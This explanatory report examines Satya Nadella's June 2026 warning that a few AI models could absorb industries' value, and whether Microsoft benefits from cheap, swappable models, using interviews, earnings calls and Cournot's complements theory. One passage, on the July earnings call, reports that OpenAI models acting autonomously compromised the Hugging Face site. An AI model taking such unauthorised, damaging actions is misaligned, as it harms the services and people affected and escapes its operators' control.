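# Does Microsoft Gain from Cheap, Interchangeable AI Models? The Interest behind Satya Nadella's June 2026 Warning

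## The June 2026 warning and the claim about Microsoft's motive

In June 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned that a few AI models could capture the value of whole industries. Commentators soon answered that the warning suited Microsoft. They said the company had spent billions on AI and now wanted models to become cheap and easy to swap.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which a company sets by training the program on large amounts of text and other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Model makers, the companies that train and sell models, usually charge by the token, a small unit of text (often a piece of a word) that a model reads or writes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their leading models secret. Other makers release open-weight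 models, whose parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter them.

A commodity, such as standard-grade wheat, is a product that buyers treat as interchangeable between sellers, so competition pushes its price towards cost. A low price alone does not make a product a commodity, since a seller can cut the price of something nobody else can match. The claim about Microsoft therefore has two parts, that models are cheap and that they are interchangeable, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

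Microsoft deals with the model makers in four ways. It is an investor, and IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future Where 'A Few Models Eat Everything They See'* describes it as OpenAI's biggest financial backer. It rents computing power to the makers through its cloud business, Azure. It is also their customer, because its Copilot assistants use other companies' models, and their competitor, because it trains its own models under the name MAI. A fall in the price of models would hurt Microsoft as an investor and a competitor but help it as a customer, so its overall interest is not obvious from any one of these roles.

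### The argument on stage

Nadella presented much of the argument in a speech before he put it in writing. On 2 June he opened Build, Microsoft's conference for software developers, in San Francisco. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft seeks to be AI's center of gravity again*, reports that he proclaimed a "new paradigm" of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Keating (2026), in *Microsoft Build 2026. Satya Nadella Keynote Executive Summary & Full Transcript*, summarizes the keynote in one thesis, that developers and companies should stop merely consuming a frontier model and take part in a "frontier intelligence ecosystem" that they own and control.

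Microsoft was also selling its own models that day. Its conference page, Microsoft (2026), lists seven, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, unveiled. According to the transcript of his presentation in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the computing power used to train frontier models had grown a trillion-fold in fifteen years and would grow another thousandfold within a few more, and Microsoft was working towards what it calls "Humanist Superintelligence". Microsoft therefore said it intended to build frontier models at the same conference where it offered customers a way to stop depending on them.

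Two days later Nadella spoke to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. In *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he talks of moving from "any one frontier model" to an ecosystem in which many companies run their own frontier intelligence. He reaches that idea by asking what Microsoft has a real chance of succeeding at. He answers that it can be a trusted supplier of a platform on which other people create more value, as he says it always has been.

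Nadella also spoke as the head of a cloud business. *微软CEO深度访谈*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that he told Thompson Microsoft had declined to sell raw processor capacity to many young AI laboratories. Those sales would have been "easy money" for Azure, but computing power was scarce, and Microsoft preferred to keep it for corporate customers, its own applications and its own model research. He said a large cloud business cannot rely on a single model company as its main customer, because the frontier laboratories will sooner or later build their own infrastructure. A cloud provider that expects its biggest customers to leave has a reason to cultivate many smaller ones, and those are the firms Nadella was urging to build their own AI systems.

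### The essay of 14 June

Nadella published "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable" on Sunday 14 June, on X and on his personal site, sn scratchpad. IBTimes UK reported that the X post had more than 28 million views. Climateer Invest reproduced most of the text the next day in a blog post, *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026).

Nadella's argument starts from the claim that earlier software enhanced what people could do, whereas AI models can continuously absorb the expertise of people and organisations and commoditize it. Suppose a model learns how the best underwriters at one insurance company judge a risk. Its maker can then sell that skill to every insurer, including those that never had good underwriters. The first company still has its expertise, but that expertise no longer gives it an advantage.

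For this to happen, the knowledge has to reach the model maker. The maker might train on what its customers type, where the contract allows it, pay experienced practitioners to demonstrate the work, or learn from published material. A firm can prevent the first by guarding its own data, but not the others, so the remedy Nadella goes on to propose protects against only part of the danger he describes.

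That remedy begins with two kinds of capital. Human capital is the knowledge, judgment, relationships and ingenuity of a firm's people. Token capital, named after the unit of text that AI models process, is the AI capability that the firm builds and owns. Nadella holds that human capital becomes more valuable as token capital grows, because people set the goals and make the connections between fields. Without them, he says, the computers run in circles. This is probably the weakest step in his argument, because it depends on what AI agents cannot yet do unsupervised, and he gives no reason to think that this limit will last.

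The learning loop is meant to make the two kinds of capital grow together. It is Nadella's name for the data, tests and training environments by which a company's AI systems improve with use, and it works roughly like this:

- The firm keeps records, or traces, of how its people and its AI agents carry out real tasks.
- Private evaluations score the results against outcomes that matter to the business, since a good mark on a public benchmark may mean little for, say, the firm's own billing disputes.
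- The traces feed private reinforcement learning environments, practice settings in which a model attempts the firm's tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.
- A searchable knowledge base holds the firm's institutional memory, so that a model needs fewer tokens to reach an answer.

Better work then produces better traces, and the cycle repeats. Nadella calls this cycle a "hill climbing machine", after a computer science search method that repeatedly makes a small change and keeps it if the score rises.

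Nadella proposes to test whether a firm controls its loop by asking if it can replace the "generalist" model underneath without losing the "company veteran" expertise built on top. He had already described this test on a podcast around the time of Build, where he also said that a trained company-veteran agent ought to appear on the firm's balance sheet. Podcast Digest's *The Rise of the Full-Stack Builder and Hyper-Leveraged Generalist* summarises that podcast.

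Whether a firm passes depends on where it keeps its expertise. It can move traces, evaluations and a knowledge base from one model to another. Tuning is harder to move because adjustments to one model's parameters generally do not transfer to a different model, so the firm has to train again after a swap. If it tuned an open-weight model, it can keep running that copy for as long as it likes, but a tuned closed model normally runs on someone else's servers and is available only as long as the supplier supports it.

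If most firms could pass the test, general models would be nearly commodities, competing for a role that any of several could fill. Podcast Digest tells investors that where the model is swappable, the value goes to whoever owns the evaluations, the traces and the harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions). Nadella presents the test as a matter of a firm's control and sovereignty, but that framing would not change its effect on model makers' prices.

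Nadella sets out his remedy before giving the warning that made the headlines. He writes that nobody should want a world in which every company cedes value to "a few models that eat everything they see". He compares it with the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing hollowed out industrial economies while the output figures looked fine. The comparison supports his point that aggregate growth can hide heavy local losses. It is less helpful about who gains, because outsourcing spread its gains among foreign workers, importers and buyers of cheap goods, whereas Nadella fears that a small number of AI systems will take all the returns. The owners of those systems could do that only if they were able to charge far more than their costs, year after year. The warning therefore holds only if frontier models do not become commodities by themselves.

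Nadella ends his argument by forecasting that if only a few models gain, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". He names no law, country or date, which makes the forecast hard to check.

Nadella contrasts this with an ethos he says he grew up with, in which a platform enables more value on top of it than it captures. Battelle (2026), in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, calls this the Gates Line and largely agrees with the ideal, though he would give control of the data to individuals before firms. He also finds the proposal convenient for Microsoft, because firms that want a learning loop will have to rely on companies like Microsoft to build it, and Microsoft had just announced models under the same label of "hill climbing machines".

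### The interview of 21 June

Nadella spoke to Bradley Olson and Tina Li of The Wall Street Journal a week after the essay. The Miami Herald's *Microsoft's CEO sends the AI industry a strong warning* dates the interview to 21 June, and most of the follow-up coverage appeared the next day.

Much of The Wall Street Journal's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella* restates the essay, but in the interview Nadella also attacked executives who announce the end of white-collar work and describe their own product as a possible weapon while asking for all the electricity to build data centres. He predicted that the public would not accept a few companies "doing all of the learning for the world". While others talked of eliminating jobs, he wanted firms to reorganise them, and he conceded that this would bring "a lot of displacement". He said the industry could not win public permission with any narrative unless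 it also changed what it did.

Nadella named no company, and reports differed on which ones he meant. The Journal's reporters took him to mean OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* identifies his targets as OpenAI and Anthropic, while the headline of The Cryptonomist's *Microsoft AI monopoly warning* (2026) names OpenAI and Google. Nadella told the Journal there was room for every company to thrive, and a Microsoft spokesman said that his push was not a "zero-sum game" and that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic would continue.

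Olson and Li, who reported the interview, added context about Microsoft's recent conduct. The company had a suite of low-cost models and an agent called Copilot Cowork that lets users choose cheaper models, and it was considering hosting a version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's very cheap model. The reporters also gave a motive, writing that Microsoft lacked a competitive frontier model and decided to use its wealth to join the companies "trying to turn models into commodities". As evidence of Microsoft's weakness, they cited the market research firm Recon Analytics, which found that Copilot subscribers in late 2025 increasingly preferred rivals such as Google's Gemini. They cited no document and quoted no one at Microsoft to support their account of the decision.

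### "Monopoly" and "commodity"

The word "monopoly", which came to stand for Nadella's position in June, came more from editors than from him. It does not appear in the Journal's article or in the long extracts from the essay that Climateer Invest and Battelle reproduced. It appeared in headlines such as The Monexus' *Nadella's anti-monopoly moment* (2026) on 15 June, and a week later The Cryptonomist wrote that his remarks amounted to a monopoly warning. Other headlines stayed closer to the text. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'* (Moore, 2026) quotes a phrase that is very nearly Nadella's own.

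The difference affects what has to be tested. A monopoly has a single seller, but Nadella speaks throughout of a few models and complains that they take value from the firms that use them. Several makers competing fiercely could absorb everyone's expertise and still earn little from it, because their customers would get most of the benefit through lower prices. The firms whose knowledge the models had copied would be no better off, so his worry about lost expertise can come true without a monopoly.

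Later writers also changed what "commodity" referred to. In the essay, Nadella uses the verb form about human expertise, which he wants to protect. Olson and Li applied the noun to models. By 22 June, a line under the headline of Business Today's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella calls for an AI reset* (2026) attributed to Nadella the view that AI should become a commodity. It cited the Journal's interview, but he doesn't say that there. The attribution has some basis, since The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems* notes that he said in March 2025 that models were "getting commoditized", but observing that prices are falling is different from trying to make them fall.

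### The IBTimes article

The strongest version of the claim about Microsoft's motive is the headline of a 23 June IBTimes UK article, *After Spending Billions on AI, Microsoft Wants to Commoditize It*. The word "commoditize" appears only in the headline. The body makes the milder claim that Microsoft seems to want to depend less on any single model provider and sees long-term value in a more competitive market.

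The writer offers little evidence. The writer relies on Moneycontrol, an Indian news site, for Nadella's words, and on unnamed "reports" about cheaper models, Copilot Cowork and DeepSeek for Microsoft's conduct. All of this matches a Wall Street Journal article published two days earlier, which credits the DeepSeek story to Axios. The apparently separate sources are probably one interview and one earlier news item. The writer cites no contract, analyst or figure from Microsoft's accounts, and does not explain how Microsoft would make money from cheaper models.

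The headline also conflates two kinds of spending. Microsoft has put billions into OpenAI, and that investment would presumably lose value if models became commodities. But it is spending far more on infrastructure. IBTimes UK had reported the week before that Microsoft would spend about $190 billion in 2026 on data centres and other infrastructure. The apparent paradox of a company reducing the value of its own investments applies to the OpenAI investment but may not apply to the data centres, which can run anybody's models.

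The claim may still be true despite its poor support, and Nadella has since moved some way towards it. In December he renewed his argument on his own site in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (Nadella, 2026), this time focusing on cost. He writes that for many well-defined business tasks the return on a more capable model is already small, so a firm should ask how much intelligence a task is worth. His example is a system for processing trade claims that the consumer goods company Unilever built with Microsoft's help. The team used a frontier model to build a benchmark and collect traces, then tuned open-weight models until they did about as well on that benchmark at a fraction of the cost. Unilever kept control of the intellectual property. Nadella adds that a firm may adopt a new frontier model and replace it with a smaller one two days later.

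This comes close to recommending that customers treat models as interchangeable for routine work. It does not go as far as the headline, because Nadella still wants frontier models for difficult cases and for exploring a task at the start. He is also describing his own company's success, on a benchmark the project team built for itself.

### Interest, motive and truth

The dispute mixes three claims that need different evidence. The first is that Microsoft, taking all its roles together, would be better off if models were cheap and easy to swap. Contracts, accounts and economic reasoning can help settle this, whether or not Nadella is sincere. The second is that this interest explains why he issued the warning. The third is that the warning is right, and a few models will capture most of the value unless firms act.

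Several of Nadella's critics separate the question of whether he is right from that of Microsoft's interest in the warning. Ojha, in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, jokes that the essay's title is an excellent sentence for the head of Microsoft, which owns the place where employees work and keep their data, but adds that Nadella is probably right. Sofi, writing for the competition policy site ProMarket, also agrees with the case for switching between models, but objects that the advice would direct investment towards Azure, which benefits whichever model wins.

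Finding that Nadella has an interest in the warning changes how much weight his word deserves. If he would have given the warning whether or not it was true, his giving it is almost no evidence that it is true. The interest doesn't make his reasons any weaker, and anyone can examine them without trusting him.

Motive is the hardest of the three to establish. The Decoder assumes that Nadella is "arguing his own book", a trader's phrase for talking up what one already owns. His interview with Stratechery ten days before the essay gives this some support, because he presented the ecosystem as where Microsoft could win. But executives tend to build businesses around their beliefs as well as adopt beliefs that suit their businesses, and Nadella could have said the same things in either case.

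Microsoft would give stronger evidence of its motive by making it cheap to leave Azure, since it would then be acting on Nadella's principle against its own interest. A firm passes Nadella's swap test if it can change its model and keep its expertise. A firm could pass with every trace, evaluation and tuned model stored in Azure, and still find it very expensive to leave Microsoft. Sofi argues that firms need to be able to move between cloud providers as easily as between models, or the cloud providers will be able to abuse their position in turn.

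## What Nadella has said about AI models since 2024, and how others read it

The June essay departed less from Nadella's earlier views than headlines suggested. He had been saying for two years that most of the value in AI would lie in what companies build around models. But in 2024 he expected the models themselves to become ordinary inputs, and by 2026 he was warning that they might absorb what their customers know.

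### Two years of statements

In May 2024 Ben Thompson of Stratechery asked Nadella whether Microsoft depended too much on OpenAI. Nadella compared the partnership to Microsoft's partnership with Intel, whose processors ran most Windows PCs. He said that in the long run he believed in "horizontal specialization", where different companies supply the chips, the models and the applications. He said vertical integration, where one company makes every layer, works beautifully until one layer stops being competitive. He also thought very few markets are winner-take-all. Thompson took him to mean that models would become commodities, and asked why competition between cloud companies should then look any different from before. Nadella replied that the largest cloud companies have a "fundamental structural advantage", because in five years the world would most need computing power available everywhere.

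Four months later, Nadella used the word "commodity" himself, writing in a LinkedIn post of 16 September 2024 that as AI improves, "models themselves become more of a commodity" (reproduced on Microsoft's news site by Clarke, 2024). He added that all the value comes from how a company steers a model, grounds it (gives it relevant business data to answer from) and fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular job). The post was partly an advertisement, because it announced new features for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which does much of this for customers. In *Commodity*, Thurrott read the post as a passive-aggressive shot at OpenAI and a hint to investors to calm down.

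In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella said that model makers would fall into a "winner's curse", according to Wallstreetcn's *Microsoft CEO Deep Interview* (2025). The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder for something of uncertain value, such as drilling rights, is usually the one that overestimated it the most, and so loses money. Nadella seems to have meant a loss caused by imitation rather than overbidding. He expected a fairly powerful open-source model always to be available, so a company that paid to build the best model might soon find others getting nearly the same thing for free, and fail to recover what it spent.

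Patel put the opposite case to him. Suppose models reach human level and can learn on the job. Copies of the leading model would then be working in every occupation, and unlike human employees they could pool everything they learned, so their maker would keep pulling further ahead. Patel asked where that would leave Microsoft if another company had the leading model. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the question and concludes from Nadella's reply that he does not believe in artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

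Patel's scenario is very close to the danger Nadella describes in the June essay. When an interviewer raised it in November as a problem for Microsoft, Nadella apparently did not expect it to happen, but seven months later he was presenting it as a problem for every company.

Within days of that interview, he had begun to make his argument more general. Business Today's *‘Zero-sum thinking has no...’* (2025) describes a post on X in which he quoted Bill Gates's definition of a platform, that the economic value of everybody who uses it exceeds the value of the company that creates it. He urged companies to protect their data and independence, and to watch for partnerships that might become "extractive". Yet his main examples of healthy partnership were Microsoft's own, including a data centre complex it had designed with OpenAI. By June 2026, the Journal's reporters counted OpenAI among the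 companies he was warning against.

Gates's definition is also easier to meet than it sounds. A model qualifies as a platform if its maker's customers together gain more than the maker is worth, even if some of those customers have lost an advantage over their competitors. Nadella's June complaint was about that kind of loss.

The June interview with Stratechery contains the best explanation of what changed. Nadella told Thompson that he had at first thought of models as "stateless APIs", services that keep no record of a request after answering it. Later he thought they might be more like databases. Now he thinks they are more than that, and that a company has to build a "learning machine". A service that keeps no record is easy to replace. A database is much harder to leave because it holds the customer's records, and a system that has learned how the customer works may be harder still.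 So he went from seeing models as easy to replace to seeing them as very hard to replace, which would explain why he was relaxed in 2024 and alarmed in 2026.

In prepared remarks for the July earnings call, published by Microsoft (2026), Nadella said the company was addressing this by building a system that keeps the harness, context and memory separate from any one family of models. He said this lowers costs and also protects customers from interruption "because every model is substitutable". In 2024 he had predicted that models would become interchangeable as they improved, but he was now describing interchangeability as something Microsoft engineers and sells.

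*Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports remarks Nadella made outside the prepared text. Models "are an input", he said, and should not extract a company's knowledge. He saw no reason for customers not to use the largest models alongside cheaper ones. To illustrate the danger of relying on a single model, he cited a recent incident in which OpenAI models, acting autonomously, had compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He argued that a firm might need other models to repair the damage one had caused, and should not be "subject to the refusals of one model".

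By the October call, he was speaking more directly about competition. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports him as saying that routing, which automatically sends each request to one of several models, makes the models compete for every prompt and task. He also said that growing a cloud company through "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity" was not a business. Eastmoney's *微软财报会实录* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the call, records that Microsoft aims for its own MAI models to match the leading models within three to six months of their release, at a far lower training cost, and to pass the savings on to customers.

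That goal works only if others keep paying to build leading models for Microsoft to match, so Microsoft would lose out if the frontier laboratories could no longer afford to train new ones. It is also a much more modest goal than the superintelligence that Suleyman had presented at Build.

### Reading one: Microsoft wants cheap models

The Journal's reporters and the IBTimes UK headline gave this explanation most plainly. In *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable*, unhypedai argues more fully that the best model may become a commodity input sooner than the labs would like, and that the money would then go to whoever owns the layer that a company's AI work passes through. Microsoft could own that layer without always building the best model.

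Several of Nadella's statements are consistent with the idea that Microsoft gains from cheap AI models. According to Wallstreetcn, he told Patel that a large part of Azure's profit on AI work comes from the supporting services that customers need besides AI processors. Microsoft also pays to run models in its own products. In July, Hindustan Times' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella shares MAI AI strategy* (2026) reported that he said the MAI models would lower costs and improve Copilot, Outlook and Excel. In October, Open Magazine's *Microsoft’s AI strategy* (2026) described a plan to cut the cost of running AI while encouraging partners to build more on Microsoft's technology.

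He gave Thompson an example from the Build keynote, an agent for the American farm cooperative Land O'Lakes. Microsoft had replaced a 500-billion-parameter model with a 5-billion-parameter one and got the same outcome. "Why would I not use that?" he asked. He thinks most customers will start asking the same question now that software companies charge for AI by use, since a flat fee gave them little reason to economise.

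However, Microsoft evidently also makes money when a supplier's model is better than the alternatives, which a commodity by definition is not. According to Eastmoney, Nadella told investors in October that Azure's OpenAI service had benefited directly from major advances in OpenAI's models. In June he had told Stratechery that every day OpenAI does well, Microsoft does well.

*Behind Microsoft's AI strategy to sharpen platform edge* (Gao, 2026) offers a milder account that avoids this difficulty. In Gao's analysis, Microsoft is positioning itself as the place where customers choose among many models, which could widen its reach among businesses and reduce its dependence on any one AI leader. Microsoft would not need cheap models to be independent, because two or three excellent but expensive suppliers would give it an alternative if one turned hostile. Much of what Nadella says about resilience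 and choice supports Gao's account at least as well as the stronger one.

### Reading two: Microsoft fears the model makers as software rivals

Battelle thinks Nadella is worried that OpenAI and Anthropic are about to take everyone's business, including Microsoft's. The essay reminds Battelle of the investor Marc Andreessen's 2011 slogan that software is eating the world. Software companies then took over large parts of the economy, and now AI companies may do the same to software. Battelle writes that this is an existential problem for the head of a software company worth trillions of dollars.

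Microsoft has already been through a version of this in programming. GitHub Copilot was an early tool for completing lines of code as programmers typed, and Microsoft later added a chat window and the ability to carry out tasks. Then, as Nadella told Stratechery, "Anthropic showed up with a model" that worked in a loop, acting, checking the result and acting again, so a programmer could hand over a whole task. Nadella said this agent loop was the real change. Thompson thought the start-up Cursor had outcompeted Microsoft even earlier. Nadella disputed that but readily gave Anthropic credit.

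Microsoft now buys models from companies that use the same models to compete with it. Nadella told Thompson that Microsoft would concentrate on agents for coding, security and knowledge work, and its suppliers already sell finished products in at least two of those markets. Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code, and OpenAI sells one called Codex. Anthropic's Cowork does long office tasks on a user's own computer, and Microsoft worked with Anthropic to launch a cloud version inside Copilot.

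This explanation partly conflicts with the first. If models became cheap, their makers would earn less from selling access to them and would have more reason to sell finished software, as Microsoft does. Low model prices would cut Microsoft's costs but could also bring it stronger competitors.

Patel's question in November supports Battelle's reading, since it shows that Nadella had to answer for this threat well before he wrote the essay. Battelle also raises the obvious objection to treating the threat as a problem for anyone but Microsoft. He asks whether it isn't just progress if OpenAI and Anthropic do a better job for large corporate customers. Nadella answers that customers would lose control of their intellectual property. That is a real loss, but a customer might reasonably accept it in return for a much better product.

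### Reading three: Microsoft fears a public backlash

Thompson ended the June interview by asking why Microsoft didn't pay a dividend to people living near its data centres. Nadella said he was open to all ideas, then restated the question as how the industry, "including Microsoft", gets permission to build on this scale. When Thompson brought up the fear of losing jobs, Nadella agreed that it was a problem and blamed the industry's "self-obsession about our own glory". He asked why anybody would want a company to succeed if it creates no opportunity.

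Nadella kept to this theme after the essay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, reports that in July Nadella declined to call the boom a bubble but said it would end badly unless AI raised GDP.

Ojha argues that no government wants a handful of private laboratories to control the economy's thinking, and that the ecosystem the essay proposes reduces that threat by spreading power among more companies and giving regulators "more seams to grab". It also makes Microsoft the control point through which the most advanced AI reaches the rest of the economy. On this account, Nadella is offering governments and large companies a version of AI they can tolerate.

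The essay's remedy does very little for the people most likely to object. Someone who lives beside a data centre cares about electricity bills, water and noise, and gains nothing if an insurance company keeps its own evaluations. A clerk who loses their job is no better off if the employer owns the system that replaced them. If Nadella mainly feared a popular backlash, we would expect him to write much more about workers and neighbours. The essay fits better with a worry about corporate customers and regulators, who care which companies control the models.

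Nadella's emphasis also varied with his audience. In his prepared remarks on the July earnings call, he focused on cost and on customers' control of their intellectual property, and did not mention needing the public's permission. His closing promise to "ensure the benefits of AI flow broadly" was about as close as he came. An earnings call is a poor place to dwell on public anger, so the omission is only weak evidence that losing the public's permission is not his main fear.

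### Reading four: Nadella believes it

The simplest explanation is that Nadella wrote the essay because he thinks it is true. Ojha comes close to this view when he says Nadella is probably right, although a person can argue for something true without believing it. Battelle seems to regard the worry as both sincere and self-interested.

Nadella has been fairly consistent, which is some evidence that he is sincere. He was defending specialisation and many suppliers in 2024, when Microsoft was very closely tied to a single laboratory and had an obvious reason to praise that laboratory's lead. But Microsoft has sold platforms throughout his thirty years there, so its interest has not changed either, and it is hard to tell whether his position comes from belief or from that interest.

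The more useful evidence comes from cases where his principle conflicts with Microsoft's own interests. When AI chips ran short, for example, a company devoted to helping others build value on its platform might be expected to supply them before itself, or at least equally. Stanciuc reports that Copilot gets chips before Azure's customers do. In June, Thompson had raised with Nadella the customers' complaint that they were competing against their own supplier. Nadella answered that Microsoft did not want to disappoint its business customers, and pointed to the young AI laboratories it was turning away. That is a reasonable way to run a company, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Microsoft puts the value created on its platform ahead of its own.

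Thompson suggested that the deep customisation Nadella was promoting is possible only with MAI models, and Nadella agreed. Later in the same conversation, Nadella said that customers could tune an open-weight model elsewhere and run it in Copilot with "no problem". If both statements are accurate, customers can leave the MAI models, but they can get the deepest customisation only with a model that Microsoft controls.

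### What would tell the readings apart

Several of these readings could be true at once, since a large company usually has more than one reason for what it does. But they lead to different expectations about how Microsoft will act.

| If this is the main reason | Microsoft would be likely to | This would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It wants cheap models | steer customers to the cheapest adequate model, whoever makes it, and price MAI models low | charging a premium for MAI models once they are good enough to earn one |
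| It fears model makers as software rivals | keep the harness and customers' office data inside its own products, and make life harder for rival agents | giving rival agents the same access as Copilot at the same price |
| It fears a backlash | spend on workers and on communities near data centres, even where this wins no customers | pressing ahead with building against strong local opposition |
| Nadella believes the essay | let customers take their traces, tuned models and agents to another cloud cheaply | exempting Azure from the rule it applies to models |

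Some of the conduct that commentators cite most often does little to show which explanation of Microsoft's motives is right, because it is about equally likely under all of them. Microsoft offers more than 11,000 models, and it told investors in July that the number of customers building with models from several providers had grown fivefold since the start of the year. A company would offer that choice whether it sought cheap models, feared its suppliers, or had a chief executive who simply believed in choice.

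Access to office data is a better test of Microsoft's motive. Nadella told Thompson that Work IQ, the layer of Microsoft 365 that holds the contents of a company's documents, messages and meetings, was now open to agents working "from any place", and that this would require charging by use. If Microsoft mainly feared rival agents, it would want to keep them out or charge them more than Copilot pays. If it mainly wanted cheap models, it would have no reason to care whose agent used the data, so long as the customer paid. The terms Microsoft sets for outside agents are therefore better evidence of its motive than the fact that it lets them in.

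### Why statements cannot settle the motive

Nadella told Thompson that the ecosystem gives Microsoft a "unique competitive angle", which shows he knew the argument was good for Microsoft. The claim about his motive requires that he would have kept quiet if the argument had been bad for Microsoft, and the remark doesn't show that.

Nadella also had different purposes and audiences. He used the LinkedIn post to launch a product and the earnings calls to persuade investors, and on CNN he was speaking to the general public. Comparing the statements can show whether he tells one audience something he denies to another, but not which of several compatible reasons moved him, and he may not know himself.

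A speaker's interest is more likely to show in what they leave out than in a false statement. On the July call, Nadella argued that a company should not be stuck if its only model refuses a task or disappears. Ojha had made much the same point in June, calling it a "hostage situation" when a company must hope that one laboratory will keep liking it and charging it reasonably. The argument is sound whoever makes it, and a customer could check it by asking what would stop working if a particular model vanished. The customer could ask the same about the harness or Azure, but Nadella has less to say about those.

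A comment beneath Ojha's essay takes this further. Customers who can swap one model for another have power over the model makers. But if any platform can plug in any model, customers can swap platforms too, and Microsoft's harness is no better protected than the models. The commenter thinks Microsoft is betting that models will become interchangeable first, while the laboratories are betting that platforms will. The commenter expects the profit to go to "whoever's layer commoditises second".

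## Why a seller of cloud services can gain from cheap models

The prediction that profit will go to the layer that becomes a commodity second depends on an older idea about complements, which are products that people buy together, such as cars and petrol. An AI model and the computing power that runs it are also complements. When one complement becomes cheaper, people buy more of both, which helps whoever sells the other. Microsoft rents out computing power, so by this reasoning it should want models to be cheap. But the reasoning holds only under certain conditions, which Microsoft may not meet.

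### Two monopolists and the price of brass

The theory dates from 1838, when the French mathematician Cournot imagined one company that controls all the copper and another that controls all the zinc, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*. The metals cost nothing to produce and are useful only for making brass. Buyers care only about the price of brass, which is the sum of what the two companies charge.

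Cournot proved that the companies would earn equal profits and that brass would cost more than if one company owned both metals. When the copper company raises its price, it keeps the whole increase, but the drop in brass sales hurts the zinc company too. The copper company ignores the zinc company's loss, so it charges more than would be best for the two together. The zinc company does the same. Economists now call this double marginalization. Cournot found it remarkable that a merger would help customers here, since a merger of two competing copper companies would hurt them.

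Salinger (2008) uses sandwiches to explain the problem in *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*. One company has a monopoly on peanut butter and another on jelly, and customers insist on an ounce of each in every sandwich. An eight-ounce jar of either costs $2 to make and sells for $4. Each company sells 2 million jars a year, for a profit of $4 million. If customers paid 90 cents for the filling of a sandwich instead of a dollar, each company would sell 2.6 million jars a year.

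The jelly company could bring that about alone by cutting its price to $3.20, but its profit would fall to $3.12 million, so it has no reason to. The peanut butter company would then make $5.2 million without changing its own price. If both companies cut their prices to $3.60, each would make $4.16 million. Each company would therefore like prices to fall but would much prefer that the other cut its price.

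### A model maker and a cloud platform

Suppose that every AI task needs one unit of a model and one unit of a cloud platform, and that one company has a monopoly on each. Customers look only at the total price, and the number of tasks they run is

Q = 120 − (model price + platform price).

For simplicity, neither company has any costs, so each earns its price times Q. If the model maker charges *m*, the platform's best price is half of (120 − *m*). Likewise, the model maker's best price is half of 120 minus the platform's price. Both conditions hold only when each company charges 40. Customers then pay 80 per task and run 40 tasks, and each company earns 1,600.

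If models become free, the platform's best price rises to 60, customers run 60 tasks, and the platform earns 3,600. Most of the gain comes from extra sales, because the platform would earn 3,200 even if it kept its price at 40. Customers also gain, because each task costs them 60 instead of 80, so only the model maker loses.

A platform in this position would want free models even if it owned a large part of the model maker, because with free models it alone earns 3,600, the most that all sellers in this market could earn together.

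Cournot also showed that the total price rises as more monopolists supply parts of the same product. If a third company had a monopoly on the chips, each of the three would charge 30 and earn 900. So a cloud company has the same reason to want cheap chips as it has to want cheap models, and model makers have the same reason to want cheap cloud services.

### When the owner does better with expensive models

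The platform in that example was free to raise its price. Suppose instead that it would lose its customers to rival clouds if it charged more than 10. The model maker, still a monopolist, now charges 55 and customers run 55 tasks, so the model maker earns 3,025 and the platform earns 550. If models became free, customers would run 110 tasks and the platform would earn 1,100. The platform would still gain, but far less than when it could raise its price freely.

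A stake in the model maker can reverse the result. Suppose the platform's owner holds 27% of the model maker, roughly Microsoft's share of OpenAI. With expensive models, it receives 550 from the platform and 817 from its stake, a total of 1,367. With free models, it receives only the 1,100 from the platform.

| Who can set prices | Model price | Platform price | Tasks | Platform earns | Platform plus 27% of model maker |
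|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies are monopolists | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 2,032 |
| Models are free, platform is a monopolist | 0 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Model maker is a monopolist, rivals hold the platform to 10 | 55 | 10 | 55 | 550 | 1,367 |
| Models are free, rivals hold the platform to 10 | 0 | 10 | 110 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

With the platform's price held at 10, the owner prefers expensive models once its stake exceeds about 18%. With a stake of 27%, it prefers free models once the platform can charge more than about 14. These thresholds come from an invented demand curve, so they don't measure Microsoft's actual gains or losses. But they show that working out Microsoft's interest requires weighing its cloud business against its stake in OpenAI.

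The example also probably overstates the importance of the stake, because it assumes that OpenAI makes every model. If OpenAI earned only half of the model makers' profits, 27% of OpenAI would amount to 13.5% of the total. Even if the makers together kept the price at 55, the owner would then receive 958, less than it would with free models. A fall in prices that hurts Anthropic and Google costs Microsoft much less than one that hurts OpenAI. However, Microsoft also takes a percentage of OpenAI's revenue, which works like a larger stake.

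### Scarce computing power

The argument so far applies to a platform that can serve everyone who wants to buy, but Microsoft has told investors that demand for Azure exceeds its capacity, as Sofi notes. Cheaper models therefore cannot increase the amount of computing that Azure sells, at least until Microsoft adds capacity, but they can still increase what customers will pay for it.

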